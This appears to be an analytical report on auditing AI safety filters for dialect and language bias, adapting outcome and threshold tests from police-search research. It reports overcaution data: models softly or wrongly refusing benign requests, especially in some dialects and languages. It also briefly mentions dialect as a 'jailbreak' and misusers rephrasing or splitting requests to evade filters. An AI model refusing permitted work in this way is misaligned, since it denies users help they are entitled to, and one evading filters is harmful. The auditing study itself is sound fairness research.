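The researchers then tested two safeguards built into an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the numerical form of the prompt, spoiled about 20% of benign images requested in standard English and 40% to 50% of those requested in the other dialects. An image counted as spoiled if it matched the request much less closely than the image generated without the safeguard. This measure is coarse because an image can get worse for reasons unrelated to censorship. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image while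 it forms, spoiled less than 1% in every dialect. Without either safeguard, dialect had little effect on how toxic the images were. The problem therefore seems to lie mainly in how the safeguards process text.

### Typing errors as a control

A filter might flag dialect only because the text is unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to each standard English prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by CLIP. If unfamiliarity alone explained the flagging, the errors should change the filter's decisions about as much as the dialect did.

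African American English raised the share of benign prompts that NSFW-T flagged by 16.8 percentage points, while equally large typing errors raised it by 0.03 points. The skateboard prompt that scored 0.92 in African American English scored 0.04 with typing errors. On toxic prompts, African American English raised the share flagged by 16.5 points, but typing errors lowered it by 3.8 points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to dialect and not to unfamiliar text in general, but their figures for the other two filters are mixed. African American English raised LatentGuard's flags on benign prompts by 4.3 points, and typing errors alone raised them by 3.1. With Jamaican English, the errors had a larger effect than the dialect (5.2 points against 2.7). OpenAI's service caught 4.6 points fewer toxic prompts in Jamaican English, and typing errors account for 2.8 of those points.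 Unfamiliarity could therefore account for much of the rise in LatentGuard's false flags and part of the rise in OpenAI's misses. It can't account for LatentGuard's largest change, a 15.1-point rise in the share of toxic prompts it caught in African American English, because typing errors lowered that share by 3.6 points. Where unfamiliarity is the cause, the effect on users is the same, but a provider might fix it by training on more varied spelling, without needing examples of each dialect.

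NSFW-T may be reacting to informal language, which many standard English speakers also use, rather than to dialect. The control doesn't rule this out, because random typing errors scramble letters but don't add casual phrases such as "and stuff" or "all messed up", which occur in several of the dialect prompts. Testing the prompts rewritten in casual standard English would help to settle this.

### Stated identity, dialect and soft refusals

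*Dialect vs Demographics* compared prompts in which the user states their background with prompts that only suggest it through dialect. The researchers took 2,201 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete each in one sentence. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no introduction and gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. The sentence openings were always in standard English.

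The study distinguishes two kinds of refusal. In a **hard refusal**, the model says outright that it cannot or will not help. In a **soft refusal**, it avoids the task without saying no, for example by asking the user to provide the full prompt. Qwen never refused in either way. Gemma's refusals were as follows:

| User's background | Soft refusals | Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: Black | 630 (28.6%) | 7 |
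| Stated: White | 440 (20.0%) | 15 |
| Stated: Singaporean | 408 (18.5%) | 6 |
| African American English | 116 (5.3%) | 3 |
| Singapore English | 16 (0.7%) | 2 |
| Standard English, nothing stated | 95 (4.3%) | 5 |

Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard, so an auditor who counted only hard refusals would find Gemma nearly perfect. The auditor would also get the racial gap backwards, because Gemma gave more hard refusals to users described as White than to those described as Black. When soft refusals were included, users described as Black fared much worse.

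The researchers describe dialect as a "jailbreak", meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Gemma refused 5.4% of requests in African American English in total, slightly more than the 4.5% it refused in standard English when the user's identity wasn't stated. African American English looks like a way around the safeguards only in comparison with stating an identity, which raised refusals for every group, including White users. Gemma did refuse Singapore English less often than standard English with no stated identity.

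It is also unclear how many soft refusals were safety decisions. One of the openings was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and a model might reasonably ask for the rest of the sentence. But every group's requests contained the same fragments, and the introductions for Black and White users differed only in the word for race, so confusion about fragments can't explain why Gemma asked one group for clarification much more often than the other. It would help for auditors to report soft refusals separately, because they may need a different remedy.

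### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy their filters from large technology companies. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on datasets of hateful and harmless text. The larger 2025 audit added Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and sent more than five million queries.

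The 2025 audit found that false positive rates varied widely between services. On a dataset of short texts, OpenAI's service flagged 41.1% of harmless texts and Google's flagged 76.8%. On longer comments, the rates ranged from 3.3% for Perspective to 58.4% for Google. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary traffic, because the datasets concentrate on contentious subjects. In one test, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people toxic, though only 200 of them were.

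The 2024 audit also replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences. Scores rose for most minorities, most consistently for LGBTQ+ people, although the effects were fairly small. Hartmann and colleagues found in 2025 that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services over-flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies to hatred, which often repeat its vocabulary). They also often missed hatred expressed without slurs. On a dataset of such texts, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ones and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

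The figures for OpenAI on that dataset should be treated with caution because they are inconsistent. The false positive rate is 33.2% in the 2024 audit and 5.6% in the 2025 audit. Neither rate, combined with the share of hateful texts the service missed in the same audit, matches the accuracy of about 70% reported in the 2025 audit.

These datasets record whom a text is about but not who wrote it, so they can't measure how a service treats speakers of a dialect. They do support the explanation based on vocabulary.

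The choice of measure can reverse a service's ranking. Achara and Chhabra compared how often four services flagged comments about different groups, without checking whether the flags were correct. By that measure, Google's service was the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair, with the largest gaps by sexual orientation. But Google's service had the highest false positive rates in both other audits. These results are compatible because a service that flags a large share of all comments will have similar flag rates for all groups.

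### False flags in other languages

The clearest figures on how commercial chatbots treat different languages come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude refused 0.37% of benign requests on sensitive topics in English, 0.35% in Russian, 0.82% in Korean, 1.06% in Hindi and 1.09% in Arabic. Benign requests in Arabic were therefore about three times as likely to be refused as those in English, though both rates were low. Claude also gave harmless responses to slightly more of the harmful requests in Arabic (99.87%) than in English (99.11%). This suggests that Claude was more cautious in Arabic generally, not simply worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

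Gaps are much larger in some openly available models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured refusals of benign prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. A version of Olmo refused 47.9% of them in Czech, 10.2% in Chinese and 6.5% in Amharic. Llama refused 25.0% in Amharic and 4.7% in Armenian. A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation, since Amharic had the fewest false refusals of these languages in one model and the most in the other. The problem seems fixable. Extra multilingual safety training reduced the false refusal rate of another model, Apertus, from 22.1% to zero in Basque, even though that training did not include Basque.

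A filter can have a low false positive rate because it flags little, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual filters, highlights a low rate only if the filter also catches at least half of unsafe texts. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that in African languages, specialized filters either refused too much or missed harm, and performed worse than general-purpose models. It also warns that weak language skills can make a model look better at refusing than it is, because the model may give a useless answer to a dangerous question it misunderstood, without recognizing the danger.

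Other multilingual studies are harder to use to test for unfair scrutiny. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that ten models refused 18.4% of prompts across 12 South Asian languages, but this figure doesn't separate justified refusals from mistaken ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, which is a problem of missed harm. It also found that automated judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

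Safety classifiers may treat standard and regional varieties of the same language differently. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service caught 31.9% of toxic prompts in standard German but only 24.1% in Bavarian. It caught 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False flags stayed below 0.5% in all four varieties, so the service was again too lenient toward the regional ones.

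### Finding where a language gap arises

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, looked for a language gap at several stages of one system. They rebuilt MTikGuard, a research classifier that uses a TikTok video's images, transcript and any on-screen text to decide whether the video is safe for children. They ran it on 790 clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 with no clearly identifiable language.

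In its final decisions, the classifier wrongly flagged 9.9% of safe Vietnamese clips, 8.7% of safe English clips and 16.7% of safe clips in the unidentified group (two of 12). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test could have missed a large one. The Vietnamese rate would have had to be about 27% to 30% for the test to have a good chance of detecting a difference from English.

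The languages did differ at an earlier stage, where the system cuts off every clip's text after 64 word pieces. Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character than English, so it reaches the limit sooner. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and the median English clip kept 76.2%, a difference that was only narrowly statistically significant. This comparison used all 790 clips, while the comparison of false positives could use only the 200 safe ones.

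Subasi and Chudziak could also identify a clip's language from the system's internal representation of its text, but not from its representation of the video. This is unsurprising, since the text is in that language, and it doesn't imply that language influenced the decision.

The missing text may not matter much either. When the researchers removed either the speech or the on-screen text, no group's error rate changed by more than about two points, which suggests that the classifier relies mainly on the images. A system that relied more on text could make more errors under the same limit, because the missing text might contain the context that makes a remark harmless. Retraining the classifier with a longer limit would show whether the lost text changes any decisions.

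## Comparing how often flags are right

If a filter flags group B twice as often as group A, the reason may be that group B misuses the system more. The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at how such decisions turn out to test for bias. His original example, as Simoiu and colleagues summarize it, was lending. Suppose minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. An unbiased bank will lend to a smaller share of them, but those it accepts should repay as often as its white borrowers. If they repay more often, the bank has probably been rejecting minority applicants it would have accepted if they were white.

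Treating a group unfairly tends to raise its success rate when the decision grants a benefit, but lower it when the decision imposes a burden, such as a search or a flag. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching black drivers on weaker evidence. An outcome test of a filter likewise compares hit rates, the share of each group's flags that turn out to be misuse. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that the filter flags that group on weaker evidence.

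### Why the test needs no list of control variables

A benchmark test goes wrong when the auditor leaves out something the decision-maker could see, and police officers can see a lot. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) reprints a list of suspicious signs from an Illinois police manual, which no dataset of traffic stops records in full. The list includes duct tape, perfume, lawyers' business cards, and too little or too much luggage for the trip.

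The outcome test requires only each flagged user's group and whether each flag was right, because a good reason for suspicion should show up in the results. Suppose a filter flags group B more often because its members ask more questions about password cracking. If those questions are a sign of misuse, the extra flags should be right about as often as the others. If they aren't, many of the extra flags will be wrong, and group B's hit rate will fall.

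The test can also expose unfairness that adjustment would hide. Suppose officers treat an item as suspicious only because drivers of one race tend to carry it. A benchmark test that controls for the item would hide this practice. But because the item isn't a real sign of wrongdoing, searches based on it rarely find anything, which this test can detect.

Auditors of filters do need to hold the seriousness of the suspected misuse constant. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, describes the test as a comparison of the outcomes that the decision-maker cares about, and providers care about some kinds of misuse far more than others. It makes sense to flag the most harmful kinds even when misuse is less likely. If group A's flags mostly concern weapons and group B's mostly concern fraud, group A will probably have the lower hit rate even though the provider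 treats everyone alike, so hit rates are comparable only within one kind of harm.

### A model in which drivers respond to searches

Becker's argument is about the person who only just seemed suspicious enough for the officer to search, but a hit rate is an average over everyone the officer searched. Knowles and colleagues built a model in which the chance of finding something on that person equals the hit rate.

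In their model, an officer gains 1 from finding drugs and pays a cost *t* for each search, so a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs exceeds *t*. A prejudiced officer acts as if searching one race cost less than searching another. A driver who carries drugs gains *u* if no officer searches the car and loses *j* if one does. If the probability of a search is *γ*, carrying drugs pays when

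(1 − *γ*)*u* > *γj*, or equivalently *γ* < *u*/(*u* + *j*).

Officers can distinguish types of driver by traits such as age, car and manner. If drivers of one type carried drugs with a probability above *t*, officers would search all of them, and carrying would no longer be worthwhile. If the probability fell below *t*, officers would stop searching that type, and all its drivers would start carrying. The situation is stable only when officers search each type with probability *u*/(*u* + *j*) and drivers of every type carry drugs with probability *t*.

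For example, if *u* is 1 and *j* is 4, officers search 20% of the drivers of that type. If another type has twice as much to gain, officers search a third of those drivers. The search rates differ, but searches of both types succeed at the same rate, *t*. So if one group has a lower hit rate, officers must be accepting a lower chance of success when they search that group.

Knowles and colleagues applied this to 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches, although an earlier study had put their share of drivers on the road at 18%. Officers found drugs on 34% of the black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Chance could easily explain the difference between black and white drivers, so the researchers found no sign of prejudice against black drivers. The much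 lower rate for Hispanic drivers implied prejudice against them, but it came from only 97 searches.

This result has two limits. Maryland's police collected the data as part of a legal settlement over racial profiling, so the figures can't show how officers behaved before they were monitored. The study also counted any amount of an illegal drug as a hit. If police cared only about large hauls, the same data would suggest bias against white drivers.

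The model has drawn heavier criticism. Anwar and Fang (2005), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, point out that if drivers of every type are equally likely to carry drugs, as the model implies, then a nervous manner or a smell in the car doesn't help an officer decide whom to search. Yet under police guidelines, officers are supposed to base searches on such signs. Simoiu and colleagues relay the objection that the model requires every driver to know precisely how likely a search is.

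Dharmapala and Ross (2004), in a paper also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, added two realistic features to the model: police never see many offenders, and some offences are more serious than others. With these changes, the Maryland data are consistent both with prejudice against black men and with no prejudice. Anwar and Fang explain that a dealer whom police rarely see may carry drugs every day, even if officers search him whenever they see him. If such dealers are more common in one group, unbiased police should have a higher hit rate for that group, so equal hit rates would be a sign of bias against it.

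### Whether users of a filter respond in the same way

In the model, hit rates even out across groups because drivers carry drugs less often when they are more likely to be searched, and because officers shift their searches to whichever drivers carry drugs most often. Neither mechanism applies well to an AI safety filter.

Determined misusers learn within seconds that the filter has blocked a request, and they can rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking parts or open another account. These adaptations change how the misuse looks, whereas drivers in the model decide whether to offend at all. *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (Persico and Todd, 2004) comes closer to this behavior with an extension in which drivers can change some of their characteristics to avoid attention, but it still treats every driver as a potential offender who weighs the benefits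 and drawbacks of offending.

Most chatbot users aren't planning misuse that flags could deter. For example, a student may ask about toxins for her thesis. Flagging students like her twice as often won't reduce the share of misuse among their requests. It could even increase that share if honest students get tired of the blocks and leave while misusers keep trying. A classifier also doesn't shift its attention as police officers do. It flags whatever scores above the cut-off, however often those flags turn out to be right.

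In their appendix, Knowles and colleagues suggest a way to check whether drivers respond to searches as the model assumes. If they do, the hit rate should be the same at every level of suspicion, but if they don't respond, it should rise with suspicion, and an unbiased officer equalizes hit rates only for drivers right at the cut-off. The researchers couldn't run this check because they lacked data on what made officers suspicious. A provider that stores its classifier's scores can run it by sorting reviewed flags by score and seeing whether the high-scoring ones are right more often, as they will be with any useful classifier. The model therefore gives little support to using the outcome test on filters.

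### Infra-marginality

Average hit rates can mislead without the model. In an invented example, a filter flags every request with a risk above 10%, regardless of who sends it, and two groups send 1,000 requests each.

| Risk of misuse | Group A: requests | Group A: misuse | Group B: requests | Group B: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 915 | 4.6 | 840 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 60 | 3 |
| 20% (flagged) | 30 | 6 | 50 | 10 |
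| 80% (flagged) | 15 | 12 | 50 | 40 |
| **All flags** | **45** | **18** | **100** | **50** |
| **Hit rate** | | **40%** | | **50%** |

The filter applies the same 10% threshold to both groups, but an auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that it flags group A on weaker evidence, because group A has the lower hit rate. The hit rates differ because group B has more blatant misuse, which raises its average. Two thirds of group A's flags are at the 20% level, compared with half of group B's.

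The hit rate is the average of *R* over all requests with *R* ≥ *t*, but the complaint about weaker evidence concerns only *t*. Two groups can have the same *t* and quite different averages above it. This problem is called **infra-marginality** because economists call a case at the cut-off marginal and a case well beyond it infra-marginal.

Collecting more data would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 100,000 requests from each group instead of 1,000, the gap between 40% and 50% would be far too large to blame on chance. A benchmark test of the same filter would suggest the opposite, since the filter flags 10% of group B's requests and 4.5% of group A's.

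The outcome test can also miss bias. Suppose the provider adds a second classifier that reacts to group B's dialect and flags 30 of the group's 60 requests that have a 5% chance of being misuse. Group B now has 130 flags, of which about 51.5 are misuse. Its hit rate of 39.6% is almost identical to group A's 40%, so the filter passes the test. Yet it now flags some of group B's requests at a level of risk that it does not flag in group A.

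Simoiu and colleagues show that hit rates and search rates together may not be enough to identify bias either. In their example, police search 71% of "red" drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of "blue" drivers with a hit rate of 44%. Both tests suggest bias against red drivers. These four numbers could arise if officers search red drivers when their risk is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, which would be bias against red drivers. But the same numbers could equally arise if the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be bias against blue drivers, provided that innocent and guilty blue drivers are easier to tell apart.

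Such differences between groups are probably common. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination may act nervously, which makes them harder to distinguish from guilty members. Among a chatbot's users, a group with many security researchers will send many requests that look ambiguous, while a group that includes a spam operation will send many that are clearly abusive.

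Engel (2008), in *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, argues that auditors shouldn't use the test to decide whether officers are racially profiling people, because too many unrecorded factors affect officers' decisions to stop or search someone. She thinks the other available statistical methods fail for the same reason, but she accepts the test as a way to find disparities in how often searches succeed.

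Part of this objection matters less for filters. Engel is concerned with whether officers are bigoted, and a low hit rate doesn't show whether they are hostile to a group or sincerely but mistakenly believe it carries drugs more often. A classifier has no motive to uncover, and the provider should fix unequal thresholds whatever their cause. But infra-marginality affects filters as much as police, so a gap in hit rates is best treated as a reason to investigate. Because of this problem, Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which estimates each group's threshold directly.

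### Comparing decision-makers who face the same cases

Anwar and Fang instead compared officers with one another. Suppose white officers search white drivers more readily than black officers do. If neither group of officers is prejudiced, white officers should also search black drivers more readily than black officers do, because the difference lies in how willing the officers are to search anyone. If the ranking of officers reverses when the driver's race changes, at least one group must be treating drivers differently by race. The comparison works whatever the distribution of risk among drivers of each race, so infra-marginality doesn't invalidate it.

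They tested this on 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches by the Florida Highway Patrol between January 2000 and November 2001. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of stopped drivers whom officers searched, and the second is the hit rate.

| Driver | White officers | Hispanic officers | Black officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96% / 24.3% | 0.76% / 26.0% | 0.27% / 39.4% |
| Black | 1.74% / 19.9% | 1.21% / 20.8% | 0.35% / 26.0% |
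| Hispanic | 1.61% / 8.5% | 0.99% / 14.3% | 0.28% / 21.0% |

White officers searched most often and black officers least often, and their hit rates ran in the opposite order. Both rankings were the same whatever the driver's race, so Anwar and Fang found no evidence that one group of officers was prejudiced relative to another. Knowles and colleagues' ordinary outcome test would instead treat the data as proof of prejudice against both black and Hispanic drivers, because the hit rate over all officers was 25.1% for white drivers, 20.9% for black drivers and 11.5% for Hispanic drivers.

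The reassurance is weak, as Anwar and Fang acknowledge, because the rankings would still agree if all officers shared the same prejudice. The test can also miss prejudice in one group of officers if that group searches everyone more readily. A later reanalysis, *Replicability and Pitfalls in the Interpretation of Resampled Data*, could not reproduce two of the nine hit rates or the statistical significance of several rankings. It also found that the resampling method, which Anwar and Fang used to correct for officers working in different places, did not give robust results. Like the original study, it found no evidence of prejudice.

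A reversal, in which the officers who search more often differ depending on the driver's race, is more informative. Anwar and Fang cite Boston data in which black officers searched white drivers more often than white officers did, and white officers searched black drivers more often than black officers did. But they caution that officers on city streets may know more about residents of their own race, which would undermine the comparison.

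To use this test on a filter, an auditor can compare human reviewers, who are the closest match to the officers. If a provider assigns flagged conversations to reviewers at random, the reviewers all face the same mix of cases, and the auditor doesn't need to resample. If reviewer 1 then upholds more flags than reviewer 2 for standard English speakers but fewer for speakers of a dialect, at least one of them may be holding the two groups to different standards. However, a reviewer who speaks the dialect may understand the messages better, which is the Boston problem again. The comparison also covers only cases that a classifier has already flagged, so it can't reveal bias in the classifier.

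Versions of a classifier could take the place of officers in this test. The provider can run two versions on identical requests. Say the old version flags 4% of group A's requests and 9% of group B's, while the new one flags 6% and 7%. The new version is stricter toward group A and more lenient toward group B, so the ranking of the versions by strictness reverses between the groups. But the test assumes that all officers interpret the evidence in the same way, and providers release new versions precisely to change how the classifier evaluates it. The new version might just be better at recognizing group B's harmless requests.

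If the two versions use the same score and differ only in their cut-off, the assumption holds but the test cannot detect bias. The version with the lower cut-off flags at least as many requests from every group, so the ranking can never reverse, however biased the score is. I therefore expect the method to work better on reviewers than on classifiers.

### Whether extra searches find less

Infra-marginality matters only if officers or filters can rank the people they flag. If they can't, the last person searched is as likely to be guilty as the average one. *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2021) tested this with speeding stops by Texas Highway Patrol troopers.

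Troopers there searched about 1% of the drivers they stopped, but a tenth of troopers searched nobody and another tenth searched 3% or more. Which trooper stops a speeding driver at a given place and time depends largely on luck, so troopers who search a lot face similar drivers to those who search little. Troopers who searched twice as often found about twice as much contraband. They would have found less than that if troopers started with the most suspicious drivers and worked down. The extra searches were about as productive as the rest, so average and marginal hit rates were similar, and infra-marginality was not a problem.

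The Texas data also count against Knowles and colleagues' model, in which drivers carry less contraband when they are more likely to be searched. In 2014 the state sent many more troopers to the border region, and stops and searches rose sharply, but the hit rate barely changed.

A good classifier is unlikely to resemble the Texas troopers, because the flags it adds when its cut-off is lowered tend to be right less often. In the running example, lowering the cut-off from 10% to 4% would add 40 flags for group A, of which only two would be right, a hit rate of 5% compared with 40% for the original flags. The better a classifier is at ranking requests, the larger this drop tends to be, and the less can be inferred about the threshold from its average hit rate. The outcome test is therefore most trustworthy for the crudest filters, such as one that blocks every message containing a certain word.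 Such a filter is closer to the Texas case because it doesn't rank the messages it blocks. If its flags are right less often for group B, the word is weaker evidence of misuse when group B uses it.

Feigenberg and Miller also found a limit to Becker's test that is separate from infra-marginality. At the same places and times, troopers were about 160% more likely to search black drivers than white ones. Yet the extra searches by troopers who searched more often turned up contraband at about the same rate for both groups, so Becker's test, applied to marginal searches, would show bias against Hispanic drivers but not against black drivers. The researchers calculate that troopers could have found more contraband with the same total number of searches by searching all races at the same rate.

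Something similar could happen when a provider picks accounts for a manual review or an identity check. Suppose groups A and B each have 300 accounts, all with a 20% risk, and staff have time to check 250 of the 600. If they check 200 from group B and 50 from group A, the expected hit rate is 20% for both, and the outcome test detects no problem, even though group B gets four times as many checks at the same risk. This can happen at any stage that involves discretion or limited capacity, but not with a classifier that flags everything above a fixed risk.

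Feigenberg and Miller's later paper, *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches* (2024), found that police search low-income drivers more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. It also compared stops of the same driver in different vehicles and found that police were more likely to search when the vehicle suggested a low income. An auditor of a filter could similarly compare flag rates and hit rates for users who write sometimes in a dialect and sometimes in standard English. The auditor would need to match the topics, because people may ask for different things in each.

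### Hit rates in welfare fraud detection

Welfare agencies use software to pick out claims for investigation. Like a safety filter, the software uses a model to score everyone and flags the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analysed one such model, used by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. The journalists obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group makes mistakes, whether or not the model would have flagged them.

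| Comparison | Selection rate | Hit rate | Wrongly flagged, among people with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign v. Swedish background | about 2.5 times as high | 1.20 times as high | 2.4 times as often |
| No degree v. university degree | 3.31 times as high | 1.19 times as high | over 3 times as often |
| Income below v. above the median | 2.97 times as high | 1.09 times as high | over 3 times as often |
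| Women v. men | over 1.5 times as high | lower (men's is 1.08 times women's) | over 1.7 times as often |

People with a foreign background resemble group B in the running example. The model flagged them much more often, and those flags were right more often. An outcome test would therefore suggest that people with a Swedish background faced the lower bar for being flagged, though few people would conclude that from the rest of the row. Infra-marginality could explain the higher hit rate if more of the foreign-background cases had very high scores. Nobody outside the agency can check this, because the data contain no scores.

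The case that women faced a lower threshold is stronger. The model selected them more often and was right about them less often, and in the random sample they made no more mistakes than men. But the gap in hit rates is small, and a single threshold for both groups can also produce this pattern. A hit here also means any mistake in the application, deliberate or not.

The agency had designed its own fairness check, part of which amounts to a rough outcome test. This part compares a group's share of the model's flags with its share of the confirmed mistakes, and the group fails only if the two shares differ by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold is far too lax. A group that makes up half of the flags could have a hit rate a third lower than everyone else's and still pass. A group that makes up 8% of the flags would pass even if all of those flags were wrong. All the groups in the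 2017 data passed this step. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether the agency ever used the check in practice.

Few other agencies have released anything as detailed. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed its fraud model in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department redacted the details, so the public can't tell which groups fared worse, and it did not analyse race or sex. Rotterdam and France's social security agency CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for this kind of bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

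### What AI providers have published

No AI provider appears to have published hit rates by user group for its safety filters. Outsiders can't calculate them, because they would need a sample of real flags, a reliable judgement of whether each flag was right and a record of each user's group.

European regulation may bring more disclosure. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, putting it under the strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions this raises to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Even if OpenAI eventually reports how often its flags are right,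 an outcome test would need that figure for each user group.

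## Estimating the evidence standard applied to each group

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to deal with infra-marginality in police searches. It jointly estimates each group's threshold and the spread of risk within the group, using only the numbers of stops, searches and hits for each race in each police department. An auditor could run it on counts of a filter's requests, flags and hits without seeing the filter's scores.

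### How the threshold test works

Consider all the drivers of one race whom one department stops. The model assumes that their risks of carrying contraband follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine the curve. The mean, *φ*, is the base rate for these drivers. The concentration, *λ*, describes how alike they look to officers: when it is high, most drivers have a risk close to the mean, and when it is low, most look either clearly innocent or clearly guilty. Officers search everyone whose risk *R* is at or above the threshold *t*, and a search finds contraband with probability *R*. The model then predicts two rates that the auditor can observe:

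- search rate = Pr(*R* ≥ *t*), the share of drivers whose risk reaches the threshold
- hit rate = E[*R* | *R* ≥ *t*], the average risk of those drivers

Two rates can't determine three unknowns. Simoiu and colleagues therefore tie the departments together by assuming that

- log(*φ*/(1 − *φ*)) = a term for the race + a term for the department
- log *λ* = a term for the race + a term for the department

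So if the odds of carrying contraband are twice as high for one race as for another in Raleigh, they must be twice as high in every other department. The thresholds can differ freely by race and department.

The model is Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the data, and then finds which combinations of values fit the counts. It is also hierarchical, meaning that it treats a race's thresholds in different departments as draws from one common distribution. The estimate for Asian drivers in a department that stops few of them therefore relies partly on data from other departments. For each threshold, the model gives an estimate and a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the threshold with 95% probability if the model is right.

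### Thresholds in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

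The hit rates for white and black drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the ordinary outcome test would suggest bias, but the threshold test shows little sign of it.

The simpler benchmark and outcome tests both pointed to bias against black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments, but they gave conflicting results in 42. The threshold test found a lower threshold for black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department.

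In Raleigh, one of the 42, officers searched black drivers more often than white drivers (4% of stops versus 2%) and also found contraband on them more often (16% of searches versus 13%). An outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead estimated a search threshold of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In its model, the higher hit rate came from a small number of black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband.

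Simoiu and colleagues admit that it's hard to know which test is right about Raleigh. They defend the threshold test partly by noting that it agrees with the benchmark test and with earlier research, but that agreement is weak support for a method designed because the older methods were unreliable. They also have independent evidence that the high-risk drivers exist. Stops of black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband, and searches of that kind succeed 52% of the time.

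The fitted model reproduced the departments' search rates almost exactly and their hit rates to within about three percentage points. This is weak evidence for the estimated thresholds, because very different thresholds can produce the same rates. The placebo checks are more informative. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the model estimated nearly equal thresholds, as it should. The racial gap in thresholds also remained in simulations where officers' thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop.

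The levels of the thresholds are less stable than their order. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, the estimates rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers, but only to 8% for black drivers. Someone auditing a filter would similarly have to decide whether soft refusals count as flags, and that decision could change the estimates just as much.

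The police records also don't include the offence the officers suspected, so the researchers couldn't control for its seriousness. Filters usually record which policy a request seemed to violate, so an auditor can avoid this problem.

### A faster version and more police data

The original model takes hours to fit. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the beta distribution with one that computers handle more easily. They assume that every case gives off a signal, and that the signals of guilty and innocent people form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is *δ*. If *x* is the signal at the threshold and *N*(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve above *z*, then

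- search rate = (1 − *φ*) *N*(*x*) + *φ* *N*(*x* − *δ*)
- hit rate = *φ* *N*(*x* − *δ*) / search rate

This version suits filters because *δ* measures how well a filter separates misuse from benign requests, with *δ* = 0 meaning no separation.

The change cut the fitting time from nearly two hours to under a minute on data from 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City. The new thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with the original model's and were lower for black and Hispanic pedestrians than for white pedestrians in the same precinct.

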